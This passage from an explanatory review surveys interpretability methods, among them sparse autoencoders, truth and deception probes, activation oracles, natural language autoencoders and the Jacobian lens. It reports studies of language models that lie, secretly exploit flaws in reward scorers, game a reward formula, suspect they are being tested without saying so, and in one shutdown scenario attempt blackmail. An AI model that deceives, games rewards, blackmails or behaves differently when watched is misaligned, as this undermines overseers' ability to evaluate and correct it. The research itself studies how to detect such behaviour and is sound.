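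Larger dictionaries have a different problem, which is that their features may be combinations of simpler ones. Suppose a network represents colour and shape with perpendicular vectors of length 1. The activation for a blue square is then the sum of two vectors and has length $\sqrt2$. The penalty is $2\lambda$ for using the two features "blue" and "square", but only $1.41\lambda$ for using a single "blue square" feature. With three colours and three shapes, a dictionary with room for nine features may learn the nine combinations instead of the six individual colours and shapes.

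Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second sparse autoencoder on the directions of the first. It split a feature for Einstein into parts including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". This doesn't show that these parts are the network's real units. The three labels fit Max Planck just as well, so the Einstein feature must contain something more, and the second autoencoder, like the first, has an arbitrary size and random starting weights.

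Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique and complete and its units are indivisible. They doubt that larger dictionaries will produce a canonical set, and aren't sure that one exists. They advise trying several dictionary sizes and using whichever suits the task. Others are still looking for indivisible units, as in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026).

### Known and unknown concepts

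In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that simple probes had outperformed sparse autoencoders on a practical task, and made autoencoder research a lower priority. That year, Zhengxuan Wu and others reported that even simple baselines were better than sparse autoencoders at steering language models.

A probe has an advantage in such comparisons because it is trained on examples labelled with the concept. An autoencoder is trained only to reconstruct activations sparsely, which can make its features unreliable detectors. Barez and colleagues describe a problem called absorption, in which a feature for "starts with S" stays inactive on the word "short". A separate feature for "short" has absorbed part of the same direction, and the sparsity penalty favours activating one feature over two. A probe for the first letter can still detect that the word starts with S.

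Kenny Peng and others replied in 2025 that researchers should use sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts instead of acting on known ones. Barez and colleagues likewise recommend probes and other supervised methods when the concept is known. Gurnee and colleagues' work on line breaks in Claude 3.5 Haiku is a good example of discovery, since they made progress only after turning to a dictionary's features.

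This division of labour is sensible, but it gives up the larger ambition of listing every feature in a model. Paulo and Belrose recall that many researchers hoped for such a list, which might allow them to check, for example, that a model will never lie. An incomplete dictionary can't show this. If a search for deception finds no active feature, the concept may be too rare for the dictionary to include, or a combination of features with other labels may represent it. Training with another random seed might also have produced the missing feature.

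One response is to change the network to give it a more definite set of features. Barez and colleagues describe 2026 work in which Miller and others fine-tuned a language model together with its autoencoder and pushed the dictionary's directions towards being perpendicular. When the directions overlap less, there are fewer ways to break down the same activation, so training is more likely to recover the same features each time. But those features describe the modified model, and researchers would still have to show that the original model uses them.

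## Directions for truth

Checking whether a model is lying might not require a complete list of its features. Some researchers have looked for a single direction in the activations that separates true sentences from false ones. Such a direction is harder to specify than a board state, because the rules of Othello determine the colour of every square, while people have to label sentences as true or false themselves and can label only those they are already sure about.

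On those sentences, several variables usually agree: whether the sentence is true, whether the model treats it as true, whether people would say it, and whether the model is about to assert it. A direction might track any of them. They differ in the cases below, where the entries about the model are expected, not measured.

| Sentence and setting | True | Model treats it as true | People would say it | Model is about to assert it |
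|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris is in France", answering a question | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| "Paris is not in Vietnam", in a list of test sentences | yes | yes | no | no |
| "Humans have five senses", in a quiz | doubtful | unclear | yes | yes |
| "Paris is in Egypt", after a request for a wrong answer | no | no | no | yes |

If all the training sentences for a probe resemble the first, the probe could be reading any of the four columns.

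### Consistency in place of an answer key

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to find the direction without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

They turn a question such as "Are cats mammals?" into two texts, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No", and run the model on both. From each activation they subtract the average for all texts with the same ending, which is supposed to remove the trace of the word itself. A linear probe then gives each text a probability of being true, $p^+$ for "Yes" and $p^-$ for "No". Training minimises the average of

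$$L=\big[p^+-(1-p^-)\big]^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is needed because a probe that always outputs 0.5 also makes the first term zero.

Suppose the probe gives 0.9 for "Yes" and 0.2 for "No". The loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, compared with 0.25 for a probe that gives 0.5 for both. Burns and colleagues answer the question by averaging $p^+$ and $1-p^-$, which gives 0.85 here, so the answer is yes.

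The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", because a probe that gives 0 to "Yes" and 1 to "No" is as consistent as one that does the reverse. Burns and colleagues evaluated each probe using whichever reading was more accurate, so even a useless probe scores at least 50 per cent.

Over ten datasets and five models, CCS was right 71.2 per cent of the time. The models' own answers, adjusted so that each answer came up equally often, were right 67.2 per cent of the time, and probes trained with labels were right 83.7 per cent of the time. CCS's small advantage over the models' answers may only mean that a probe does better on questions where the model's answer is uncertain, so it doesn't show that the models contained knowledge missing from their answers. When the prompt included questions with wrong answers, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4 to 70.9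 per cent, while the accuracy of CCS on that model went from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent. In that model, at least, the direction seems to track something other than the answer the model will give.

### Finding Alice's opinion instead

Burns and colleagues expected few other features of a language model to be consistent in this way. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions meets the conditions perfectly. Let $h(q)$ be 1 if question $q$ has the property and 0 if it doesn't, and set $p^+=h(q)$ and $p^-=1-h(q)$. Then

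$$L=\big[h-(1-(1-h))\big]^2+\min(h,1-h)^2=0$$

For example, compare a probe for truth with one for whether the question mentions an animal:

| Question | Truth: $(p^+,p^-)$ | Animal: $(p^+,p^-)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Are whales fish? | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

Both have a loss of zero. But the proof doesn't show that a linear probe could express every such property, or that training would find it. Sutter's theorem about alignment maps had the same limitation.

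Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what training finds in practice, using film reviews and Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. They ended a random half of the prompts with the word "Banana" and the rest with "Shed". CCS classified the reviews as positive or negative no better than chance. Many of the 50 probes, which differed only in their starting values, sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word.

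A more realistic distraction had the same effect. When the prompt included the opinion of someone called Alice on whether the review was positive or negative, the probes predicted Alice's opinion. In another test, the prompt described Alice as always giving wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half the CCS probes then predicted her answers on questions about companies, but did fairly well on other topics. Probes trained with labels worked well in all these experiments, so the right answers were still in the activations, but CCS had found whichever feature was most prominent.

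The probes may not have represented Alice's opinion itself. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a probe could get the same result by checking whether her word, "positive" or "negative", matches the one at the end of the prompt. They still expect simulated opinions to be a problem for better methods, because representing what many different people believe should help a model predict text from the internet, and each person's beliefs are roughly consistent.

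CCS can also fail without a deliberately added distraction. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) applied it to LLaMA 30b, using scientific facts and their negations. The loss was low, but accuracy was only 50 to 57 per cent. In the last layer, the probe gave affirmative sentences an average score of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, so it was detecting the word "not", which the subtraction was meant to hide.

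### What labels can fix

Labels show which end of the direction means "true", but a probe trained on them can still learn something that merely coincides with truth in the training set. Levinstein and Herrmann also repeated work by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, who had trained probes on labelled statements about subjects such as animals, cities and companies. The probes were right 81 to 83 per cent of the time on scientific facts, which were not in the training data, but only 37 to 41 per cent of the time on negated facts such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

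If the word "not" had made no difference to the probes' outputs, they would have been right only about 18 per cent of the time, so it had some effect. Extra training on the affirmative versions of the same facts and on 550 negated statements about companies raised accuracy only to between 53 and 60 per cent. The probes had apparently learned a variable that matches truth in affirmative sentences.

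Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, designed their data to separate truth from such alternatives. They wrote simple statements about the locations of cities, the sizes of numbers and the meanings of Spanish words, and added versions with "not", "and" and "or". They were particularly concerned about plausibility, the probability a model assigns to a text. In LLaMA-2-70B, truth and plausibility had a correlation of 0.85 for affirmative statements about cities and −0.63 for negated ones. The second correlation is negative because the model assigns a high probability to "France" after "The city of Paris is not in", which makes the statement false.

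To find where the model might store truth, they swapped activations between a prompt with the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and one with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". Apart from the city's name and the end of the prompt, the swaps mattered most at the statement's last word and its full stop. They took activations from the full stop, where McCoy and colleagues also found whole sentences.

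In the two larger LLaMA-2 models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers were more than 95 per cent accurate on statements about Spanish translations. Probes trained on plausible and implausible text did worse than chance on some datasets where truth and plausibility are negatively correlated. These results are good evidence that the truth probes detect a property that applies across topics and differs from plausibility.

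Marks and Tegmark then tested whether the models use the direction. They found each direction by CCS, by logistic regression (a standard way to train a linear probe), or by subtracting the average activation of false statements from that of true ones. They gave a model statements about Spanish words to label as TRUE or FALSE. They then added the direction to the activations of false statements or subtracted it from those of true ones. The table gives the effect as a share of the normal difference between true and false statements, so 0 means no effect and 1 means a complete reversal.

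| Training data and method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities, difference of averages | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations, logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations, difference of averages | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
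| Cities and negations, CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Plausible and implausible text, difference of averages | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The three methods classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but in the smaller model their directions had very different effects. Marks and Tegmark explain that logistic regression finds a direction tilted to reduce interference from other features. A probe can therefore read a variable correctly along a direction that works poorly for changing it.

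The last row complicates the claim about truth. The direction for plausibility is a bad truth probe, yet adding it often caused the models to label false translations as true. Truth and plausibility have a correlation of 0.95 in these statements, so the models' answers may partly depend on plausibility. Repeating the intervention on negated translations, where the correlation is −0.89, would help separate the effects of the two. Marks and Tegmark also say they can't distinguish truth from being commonly believed or easy to verify, because all their statements are uncontroversial.

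### A second direction for negation

Bürger and colleagues, in *Truth is Universal*, explain the trouble with negation by using two directions. Let $\tau$ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let $s$ be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The activation is then roughly

$$h\approx\mu+\tau\,t_G+\tau s\,t_P$$

where $\mu$ is an average for the topic, $t_G$ is a general truth direction, and $t_P$ is a direction whose relation to truth reverses under negation. The product $\tau s$ is 1 both for "Paris is in France" and for "Paris is not in France", so $t_P$ records whether the two places belong together. Marks and Tegmark had suspected that a feature for "close association" was interfering with their probes.

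In affirmative statements, the difference between the true and false averages is $2(t_G+t_P)$. In negated ones, it is $2(t_G-t_P)$. How well a probe trained on affirmative statements does on negated ones depends on the product of these directions:

$$(t_G+t_P)\cdot(t_G-t_P)=\lVert t_G\rVert^2-\lVert t_P\rVert^2$$

If $t_G$ and $t_P$ are equally long, the probe does no better than chance. If $t_P$ is longer, the probe does worse than chance, as Levinstein and Herrmann's did, though the formula applies only loosely to their probes because they were nonlinear. The formula also fits what Marks and Tegmark saw in LLaMA-2-13B. The directions for cities and negated cities were opposite in early layers, then at right angles, and finally aligned, as should happen if $t_G$ grows relative to $t_P$.

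Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels $t_P$ and leaves $t_G$. Bürger and colleagues report 94 per cent accuracy on simple statements and 95 per cent on more complex lies. The specification of truth has therefore changed from one direction to a direction within a plane, which explains when the old specification fails. But the formula covers only negation, and other kinds of sentence may need further terms.

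### Probes for deceptive answers

A model that deceives someone may still represent the truth correctly, so a detector has to find a gap between the model's statements and what it represents as true. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a probe for this in 2025. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), which reproduces their work, describes a linear probe after layer 22 of Llama 3.3 70B. The probe's training data pairs instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive, and all the accompanying statements are true. The threshold was set using 1,000 ordinary requests.

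Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested their probe on the model's own answers in role-plays that gave it a motive to lie, in an insider-trading scenario, and on a test where it deliberately did badly. They reported AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999, where the AUROC is the probability that a random deceptive answer scores higher than a random honest one. With the threshold set to flag 1 per cent of ordinary chats, the probe flagged 95 to 99 per cent of the deceptive answers.

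These figures are impressive, but it is less clear what the probe measures. Its training data contains no false statements, so it can't have learned to detect them from that data. Because the two halves of each pair differ in their instructions, the probe may track an intention to deceive, or only whether someone has asked the model to act deceptively.

Smith and colleagues argued in 2025 that such questions are hard to settle because researchers lack clear examples of deception and honesty. A false answer may be a mistake, and a model that lies in a role-play may be following a script without deceiving anyone. To label an answer as deceptive, researchers have to know what the model believes and is trying to do, which is what a deception detector is supposed to reveal.

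One way around this is to train models to lie and check what they believe by other means. The UK's AI Security Institute describes 13 such models, whose hidden beliefs researchers verified in the models' written reasoning. The researchers tested four detectors on these models and on 31 openly available models that they had prompted to lie. On prompted lies, all four detectors did better on more capable models. On the trained liars, the two activation probes and a detector based on output probabilities did much worse. Only a judge that read the written reasoning still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the researchers had used the same kind of reasoning to verify the beliefs. In their summary, *Did You Lie?*, the researchers conclude that existing detectors aren't good enough to support confident claims about when a model is lying.

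Other recent work points to the training data. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight earlier probes on role-play with "anti-factual" personas. All eight are linear, so they differ mainly in their training sets. Some that their developers call deception probes were in effect trained on examples of lying. A probe trained on bare factual statements, as in Marks and Tegmark's work, can perform poorly on text in chat format.

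*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) finds that probes trained on any one of five types of truth work on the other four. They do poorly on sycophantic lies (ones that tell users what they want to hear) and in conversations where the user expects false statements. In ordinary conversations, the true answer is also the expected one, so probes can easily confuse the two. Similarly, *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that a probe fitted only to answers that comply with the prompt can't distinguish the true answer from the one the prompt calls for, although truth can still be read linearly from the activations.

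Training on more varied data can help probes generalize. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) reports that probes with AUROCs above 0.96 on clean tests became very unreliable when the text changed. After training on several writing styles, they averaged about 0.98 on styles they hadn't seen. The broader training also removed an apparent tendency for probes to get worse in larger models. However, a new style is a fairly mild change, because what counts as deception stays the same.

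Even a perfect lie detector would miss some deception. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested three open models and found that some reliably mislead people without saying anything false. For example, a car dealer can hide an accident by truthfully saying "I've never had trouble with it," and a probe for falsehood would have nothing to detect.

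### When a direction would count as a belief

Levinstein and Herrmann give an example of how an accurate probe can fail to report a model's beliefs. Suppose your uncle's predictions about share prices are always wrong. You can make excellent forecasts by reversing them, but he doesn't believe your forecasts or buy shares based on them. A probe could extract the truth from a network in the same way.

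In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, the same two philosophers propose four conditions, each a matter of degree, for calling an internal representation a belief.

- **Accuracy:** the representation should mostly be right about things the model is in a position to know.
- **Coherence:** it should respect logic, give the same value to sentences with the same meaning, and extend to combinations of sentences.
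- **Uniformity:** the same rule should read it in every subject area.
- **Use:** the model should rely on it, in the way one relies on a belief, when working out what to write.

Accuracy is the easiest to test, but only on settled questions. On those questions, the true statements are also the ones that are widely accepted or easy to look up, so a high score can't rule out that a probe is detecting one of those properties instead. Coherence can be tested without an answer key. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model shouldn't be confident both that it is and that it isn't. The work on CCS shows that this test rules out little, because a probe for "true and commonly believed" would also give a statement and its denial probabilities that add up to 1.

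Transfer tests such as Marks and Tegmark's check uniformity directly. Herrmann and Levinstein treat this condition as partly practical, because a representation that needs a different rule for every topic would be little help to anyone trying to read it. What counts as uniform can therefore change with the tools. For example, $t_G$ gives one rule for affirmative and negated sentences, whose separate directions had looked like evidence against uniformity.

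Use is the hardest to check because the effect a false belief should have on a model's answers depends on the model's goal. An honest model and a liar both benefit from knowing the truth but say different things. By contrast, changing a noun from plural to singular should change the next verb in a known way. Marks and Tegmark's intervention covers only the task of labelling statements as true or false. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest a broader kind of test. Suppose somebody who wants to stay dry asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If the experimenter pushes the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, the model should start recommending the newspaper. An experiment could check this over many practical questions, if the questions make the goal clear.

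They doubt that behaviour alone would be enough, because in 2024 they considered a language model's behaviour too limited to reveal stable beliefs. Others rely on it. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) treats what a model says consistently across related questions as what it believes, and finds that larger models pass these consistency checks more often, but a model that stayed in character as Alice would also pass them. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin (2026) uses a more demanding test, inferring a single degree of belief from a model's outputs and checking whether it predicts the answers to new prompts. It predicts them well enough in highly capable models that Smolin considers "belief" a useful description.

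Smolin's method doesn't locate the belief in the network, and truth probes don't show whether the direction they find guides behaviour in general. An experimenter could combine them by shifting a model's activations along $t_G$ and checking whether the degree of belief inferred from its choices changes by a matching amount.

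## Activations translated into words

A truth probe tests for one property, which a researcher has to choose in advance. It would be more convenient to get an explanation in English of what an activation means, and several groups have trained language models to write one. In the work on neurons, GPT-4 received only the texts that activate a neuron, whereas these models receive the activation itself. Their explanations are easy to read but hard to check, because a language model can write plausible sentences about almost anything.

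### Asking questions about an activation

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned copies of four language models to answer questions about activations from the originals. The copy, called an oracle, receives a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" with a placeholder token for each activation. At an early layer, the experimenters add the activation $v$ to the placeholder's own activation $h$, scaled to the same length:

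$$h'=h+\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

The oracles learned from about a million examples with known answers. In each example, the oracle had to answer a question about instructions the original model had received, make a yes-or-no judgement about a text, or give the words just before or after the point the activation came from.

Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on models that hide information. One set of models gives hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that looks inside the model. They also warn that an oracle will usually give an answer even when its confidence is low, because it was not trained to express doubt.

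### Whose knowledge is in the answer

Suppose an activation comes from the words "United States" and the question is about the country's currency. A translator that can recover those two words can answer "dollar" from its own knowledge, whether or not the original model had represented the currency. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, raised this objection against the forerunners of activation oracles. (They are not the Li and colleagues who trained Othello-GPT.)

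Researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B the original text and the question, but no activation. It was right 64 per cent of the time across six kinds of question, as often as a trained translator that had the activations. They also trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from the activations, and answers based on these reconstructions were about as accurate as the translator's on most tasks. High scores on such questions therefore can't show that a translator reports anything beyond the text.

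To separate the two sources of knowledge, Li and colleagues invented people and trained only the original model on their biographies. The prompt contained just a person's name, so neither the prompt nor the translator's training gave the answer. In one version, the facts fitted the names, as when somebody with an Italian name comes from Italy. In another, the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, and in a third, they made up both the names and the facts. These are averages over six facts, including country and favourite food:

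| Facts about the invented people | Name only, no activation | Trained translator with activations |
|---|---|---|
| Fit the names | 15.2% | 32.7% |
| Shuffled | 1.2% | 3.5% |
| Entirely made up | 0% | 0% |

The translator did fairly well only when the fact could be guessed from the name. Its answers matched the unshuffled facts better than the shuffled ones, even when the activations came from the model that had learned the shuffled facts. Li and colleagues also reversed the arrangement, so that the translator had learned about the made-up people and the original model hadn't. The translator still answered correctly between 12 and 45 per cent of the time, depending on the fact. Some of these answers may be right by chance, but none can have come from the original model, because it had never learned the facts.

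The zeros in the table are harder to interpret, because the activations may barely contain the facts. In a related test, linear probes recovered them only about 25 per cent of the time. Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on more varied questions and built their own version of the shuffled test. On the open models, these oracles answered correctly about 14 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent without training. An oracle for Claude 3.5 Haiku reached 35 per cent. An oracle can therefore get some information from the activation that it couldn't have guessed, though most of its answers in this test are wrong.

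*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports similar trouble outside such controlled settings. When a model received a logic puzzle with a key fact missing, the oracle couldn't identify what the model was confused about. On topics that Chinese models censor, the oracle answered mostly from its own knowledge. It did better at detecting subtle steering before the effects showed in the text, a task closer to its training. The paper recommends routinely running the oracle without any activation as a control, and describes the limitations as fixable.

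### Text that can rebuild the activation

An oracle needs training questions with known answers, and nobody knows the full content of an activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this by checking the translation against the activation itself. Their method, developed at Anthropic, uses two copies of the model under study. One, the verbaliser $V$, turns an activation $h$ into a few short paragraphs. The other, the reconstructor $R$, turns those paragraphs back into an activation. Training minimises the average of

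$$L=\lVert h-R(z)\rVert^2,\qquad z\sim V(h)$$

where $z$ is the text. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning: it writes several texts for the same activation, and training makes the ones that lead to better reconstructions more likely. The finished systems recover 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the activations.

Good reconstruction doesn't make the text true. Suppose the verbaliser writes "dog" wherever it would have written "bread" and the other way round, and the reconstructor has learned to swap the words back. If $\pi$ is this exchange, or any other reversible rewriting of texts, the new reconstructor is $R'(y)=R(\pi^{-1}(y))$, and

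$$R'(\pi(z))=R(z)$$

The loss is the same, although every text about baking now describes dogs. Similarly, the loss for contrast-consistent search didn't determine which end of a direction meant "true".

Two parts of the method keep the words close to their usual meanings. Before reinforcement learning, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train both copies on summaries of ordinary text. Claude Opus 4.5 writes these summaries while imagining what a language model would attend to. They also penalise the verbaliser for drifting too far from its earlier way of writing. In early experiments without the summaries, some runs produced garbled text while the reconstruction kept improving.

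To look for a hidden code, the researchers paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the content depends little on exact wording. But these tests wouldn't reveal whether "dog" and "bread" had been swapped, because the French translation would still have the word for "dog" where the word for "bread" belonged.

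*How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an outside test posted on the AI Alignment Forum, started some autoencoders with implausible explanations, such as describing a baking recipe as a text about dogs. Reinforcement learning raised the plausibility of these explanations only from 0.08 to 0.7 per cent. When the starting explanations were plausible, training lowered their plausibility from 21 to 7.6 per cent. The authors avoid calling the implausible explanations false, because they can't rule out that an odd description matches the underlying computation. They also leave open whether the result holds at larger scale.

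### True themes and false details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report better results for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. They used five tests in which they could predict what an activation should contain, such as a user's occupation implied by the conversation. The explanations became more informative in all three models as training went on, though some gains were small, such as a rise from 83 to 86 per cent for Opus 4.6 on one classification test. The system for Opus reconstructed activations least accurately of the three but scored best on four of the five tests, so reconstruction accuracy is at best a loose guide to how informative the explanations are.

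These tests don't resolve Li's objection. The researchers acknowledge that a language model given the original text would probably do well on all of them. They intended the tests only for comparing one autoencoder with another.

The explanations also contain many false statements about the text the model was reading. For a passage on Korean history, one explanation mentioned a source called "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", which wasn't in the passage. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations. Claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. The share of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a single claim was true.

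All these checks concern the input, which anyone can read. They can't show how often the explanations are wrong about the model's plans or suspicions, and the method is interesting mainly because it makes claims about these. To check such claims, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat an explanation as a hypothesis and look for other evidence. For example, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The explanations mentioned Russian well before the answer began, and before any obvious clue in the prompt. The researchers suspected faulty training data, and later found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

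They can also edit an explanation and turn the change into an intervention. Opus was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the explanation suggested that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers replaced the rabbit with a mouse throughout the explanation, along with related words, and calculated

$$\Delta=R(z_{\text{edited}})-R(z_{\text{original}})$$

Adding a scaled version of $\Delta$ to the activation at the end of the line produced "mouse" or "house" about half the time. Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction had no such effect on Opus.

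Another edit gives stronger evidence because it doesn't mention the expected output. Opus had to give an odd number, but its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and it almost always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and adding the resulting direction made odd numbers much more common. A random direction was less effective. But the behaviour is fragile, and the researchers say it doesn't seem to replicate on the public version of Opus.

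### Suspecting a test without saying so

A safety test may give misleading results if the model recognises that it is being tested. In one of Anthropic's scenarios, a model learns that an engineer called Kyle plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail him. Its written reasoning didn't mention a test, but an explanation of its activations contained the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

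To measure such cases, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and counted the model as aware in a transcript if at least one explanation referred to a test. On 10 of 16 evaluations, they counted it as aware in more than 5 per cent of transcripts, and on 7 of those 10, the model itself never mentioned a test. The method also flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations.

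The absolute figures mean little. If one explanation in a thousand mentioned a test by mistake, 4.9 per cent of transcripts would contain at least one such mistake among their 50 sampled tokens. On the blackmail scenario, the method also found less awareness than the model openly expressed, because the sampled tokens rarely fell near the relevant sentence. The researchers therefore rely on comparisons, including between tests and real use. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic, measured awareness stayed the same or fell each time. They also steered Opus with a direction calculated from prompts that did or didn't describe a test. Steering towards awareness increased the measure on all six evaluations they tried, and steering away reduced it.

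Steering is a better control than realistic prompts. Making a prompt realistic changes its text as well as whatever Opus infers from it, so a verbaliser that recovered the text and itself recognised a benchmark would give the same result. Steering leaves the prompts unchanged, but the experimenters add the direction for "this is a test" themselves, so the result mainly shows that the verbaliser can detect that direction.

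The translator's own knowledge also complicates Anthropic's most practical test. The researchers trained a version of Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented Oxford study of flaws in the systems that score a model's answers during training, then taught it to exploit those flaws secretly. AI agents with a natural language autoencoder could identify the cause of this behaviour without seeing any training data, while agents with sparse autoencoders couldn't do so reliably. But the verbaliser began as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already contained knowledge of the study. This hardly matters to an auditor, since the knowledge came from the altered model eitherway, but it makes the result weaker evidence about a particular activation. Still, autoencoders for a later layer began with the same knowledge and didn't mention scoring systems, which suggests that the activation did contribute.

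### Scores for every word in the vocabulary

A method from July 2026 needs no second language model. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, calculate which words an activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later. (Gurnee also led the work on line breaks.) A small change to an activation $h_t$ in some layer changes the final vector at the same token and at every later one. The Jacobian is the matrix that describes these changes, entry by entry. The researchers average it over 1,000 texts and all pairs of positions $t$ and $t'$, with $t'$ at or after $t$:

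$$J=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_t}\right],\qquad \text{scores}(h)=W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(Jh)$$

The model uses the matrix $W_U$ to turn its final vector into a score for every token. The result, called the Jacobian lens, is a ranked list of words. The average shows what the activation tends to make the model say in general, rather than what it does in a single text.

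Each word in the vocabulary has its own direction, a row of $W_UJ$. There are more words than dimensions, so together these directions could describe almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of points that can be reached by adding a few of these directions, usually at most 25, with positive weights. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the part of an activation that lies in the J-space accounts for no more than 10 per cent of its variance. This part holds meaningful content from about a third of the way through the network until shortly before the output.

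The lens often shows words that are in neither the prompt nor the answer. After "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it shows "spider". While Claude Opus 4.5 works out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens shows 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers. When a model reads a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far appear in the lens at any one time.

### Replacing the spider with an ant

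The lens is built from effects on the output, so it is no surprise that changing the J-space changes what the model says. The more informative interventions change a word that the model never says. If $v_s$ and $v_a$ are the directions for "spider" and "ant", and $c_s$ and $c_a$ are their strengths in the activation, exchanging the strengths gives

$$h'=h+(c_s-c_a)(v_a-v_s)$$

After this change, Sonnet's answer about the animal that spins webs went from 8 to 6. Over 50 questions with a similar hidden step, the exchange produced the predicted answer 54 per cent of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Exchanging the animals worked at earlier layers than exchanging the numbers did, as one would expect if the model identifies the animal first. This makes it less likely that the exchange worked only because the direction for "spider" contained some of the direction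 for "8".

Gurnee and colleagues also located the hidden step using average activations instead of the lens. They split each resulting vector into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part accounted for 10 to 15 per cent of the variance, but exchanging it changed the answer in 61 per cent of trials. Exchanging the outside part changed the answer in 28 per cent of trials, and in 6 per cent when the researchers held the J-space fixed.

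The model uses some information that doesn't pass through the J-space. When Sonnet continued a Spanish text, swapping "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space had no effect on the language it wrote. But when Sonnet was asked who wrote famous books in that language, the same swap changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. The count of characters in a line behaves similarly. While Sonnet was deciding where to break lines, no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping numbers in the J-space changed nothing. When Sonnet was asked for the count, numbers did appear, and the swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. Someone who read only the lens during line breaking would therefore miss the character count, even though the model uses it.

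The lens also gives separate evidence about unspoken suspicion. In the blackmail scenario, it showed "fake" and "fictional" while Sonnet was reading the prompt. When the researchers removed the directions for these and related words, the share of responses that openly called the scenario a test fell from 71 to 3 per cent, and Sonnet attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, compared with none before. This supports the claim more strongly than the autoencoder's explanations do, because it shows an effect on behaviour. But the related words included general ones such as "experiment" and "testing", so removing their directions may have removed more than the suspicion.

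### What "global workspace" claims

The name comes from global workspace theory in neuroscience. In this theory, many specialised processes in the brain work in parallel and outside awareness, and information becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning when it enters a shared workspace that all of them can read. Gurnee and colleagues claim that the J-space plays a similar role. The model can report its contents, change them on request, reason with them and use them for many purposes, while routine processing goes on without them.

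They don't claim that a transformer has the brain's architecture. A transformer has no obviously separate processors, and information moves forward through its layers instead of circulating in loops. They also take no position on subjective experience. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, which reproduces a small example on an open model, agrees that the results neither demonstrate nor rule out subjective experience.

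Anthropic invited several outside experts to comment on the paper, including Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory. In a note to their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they explain that the paper was still changing during their exchanges with one of its authors, partly in response to their questions. Their commentary is therefore closer to a review of work in progress than to an independent replication.

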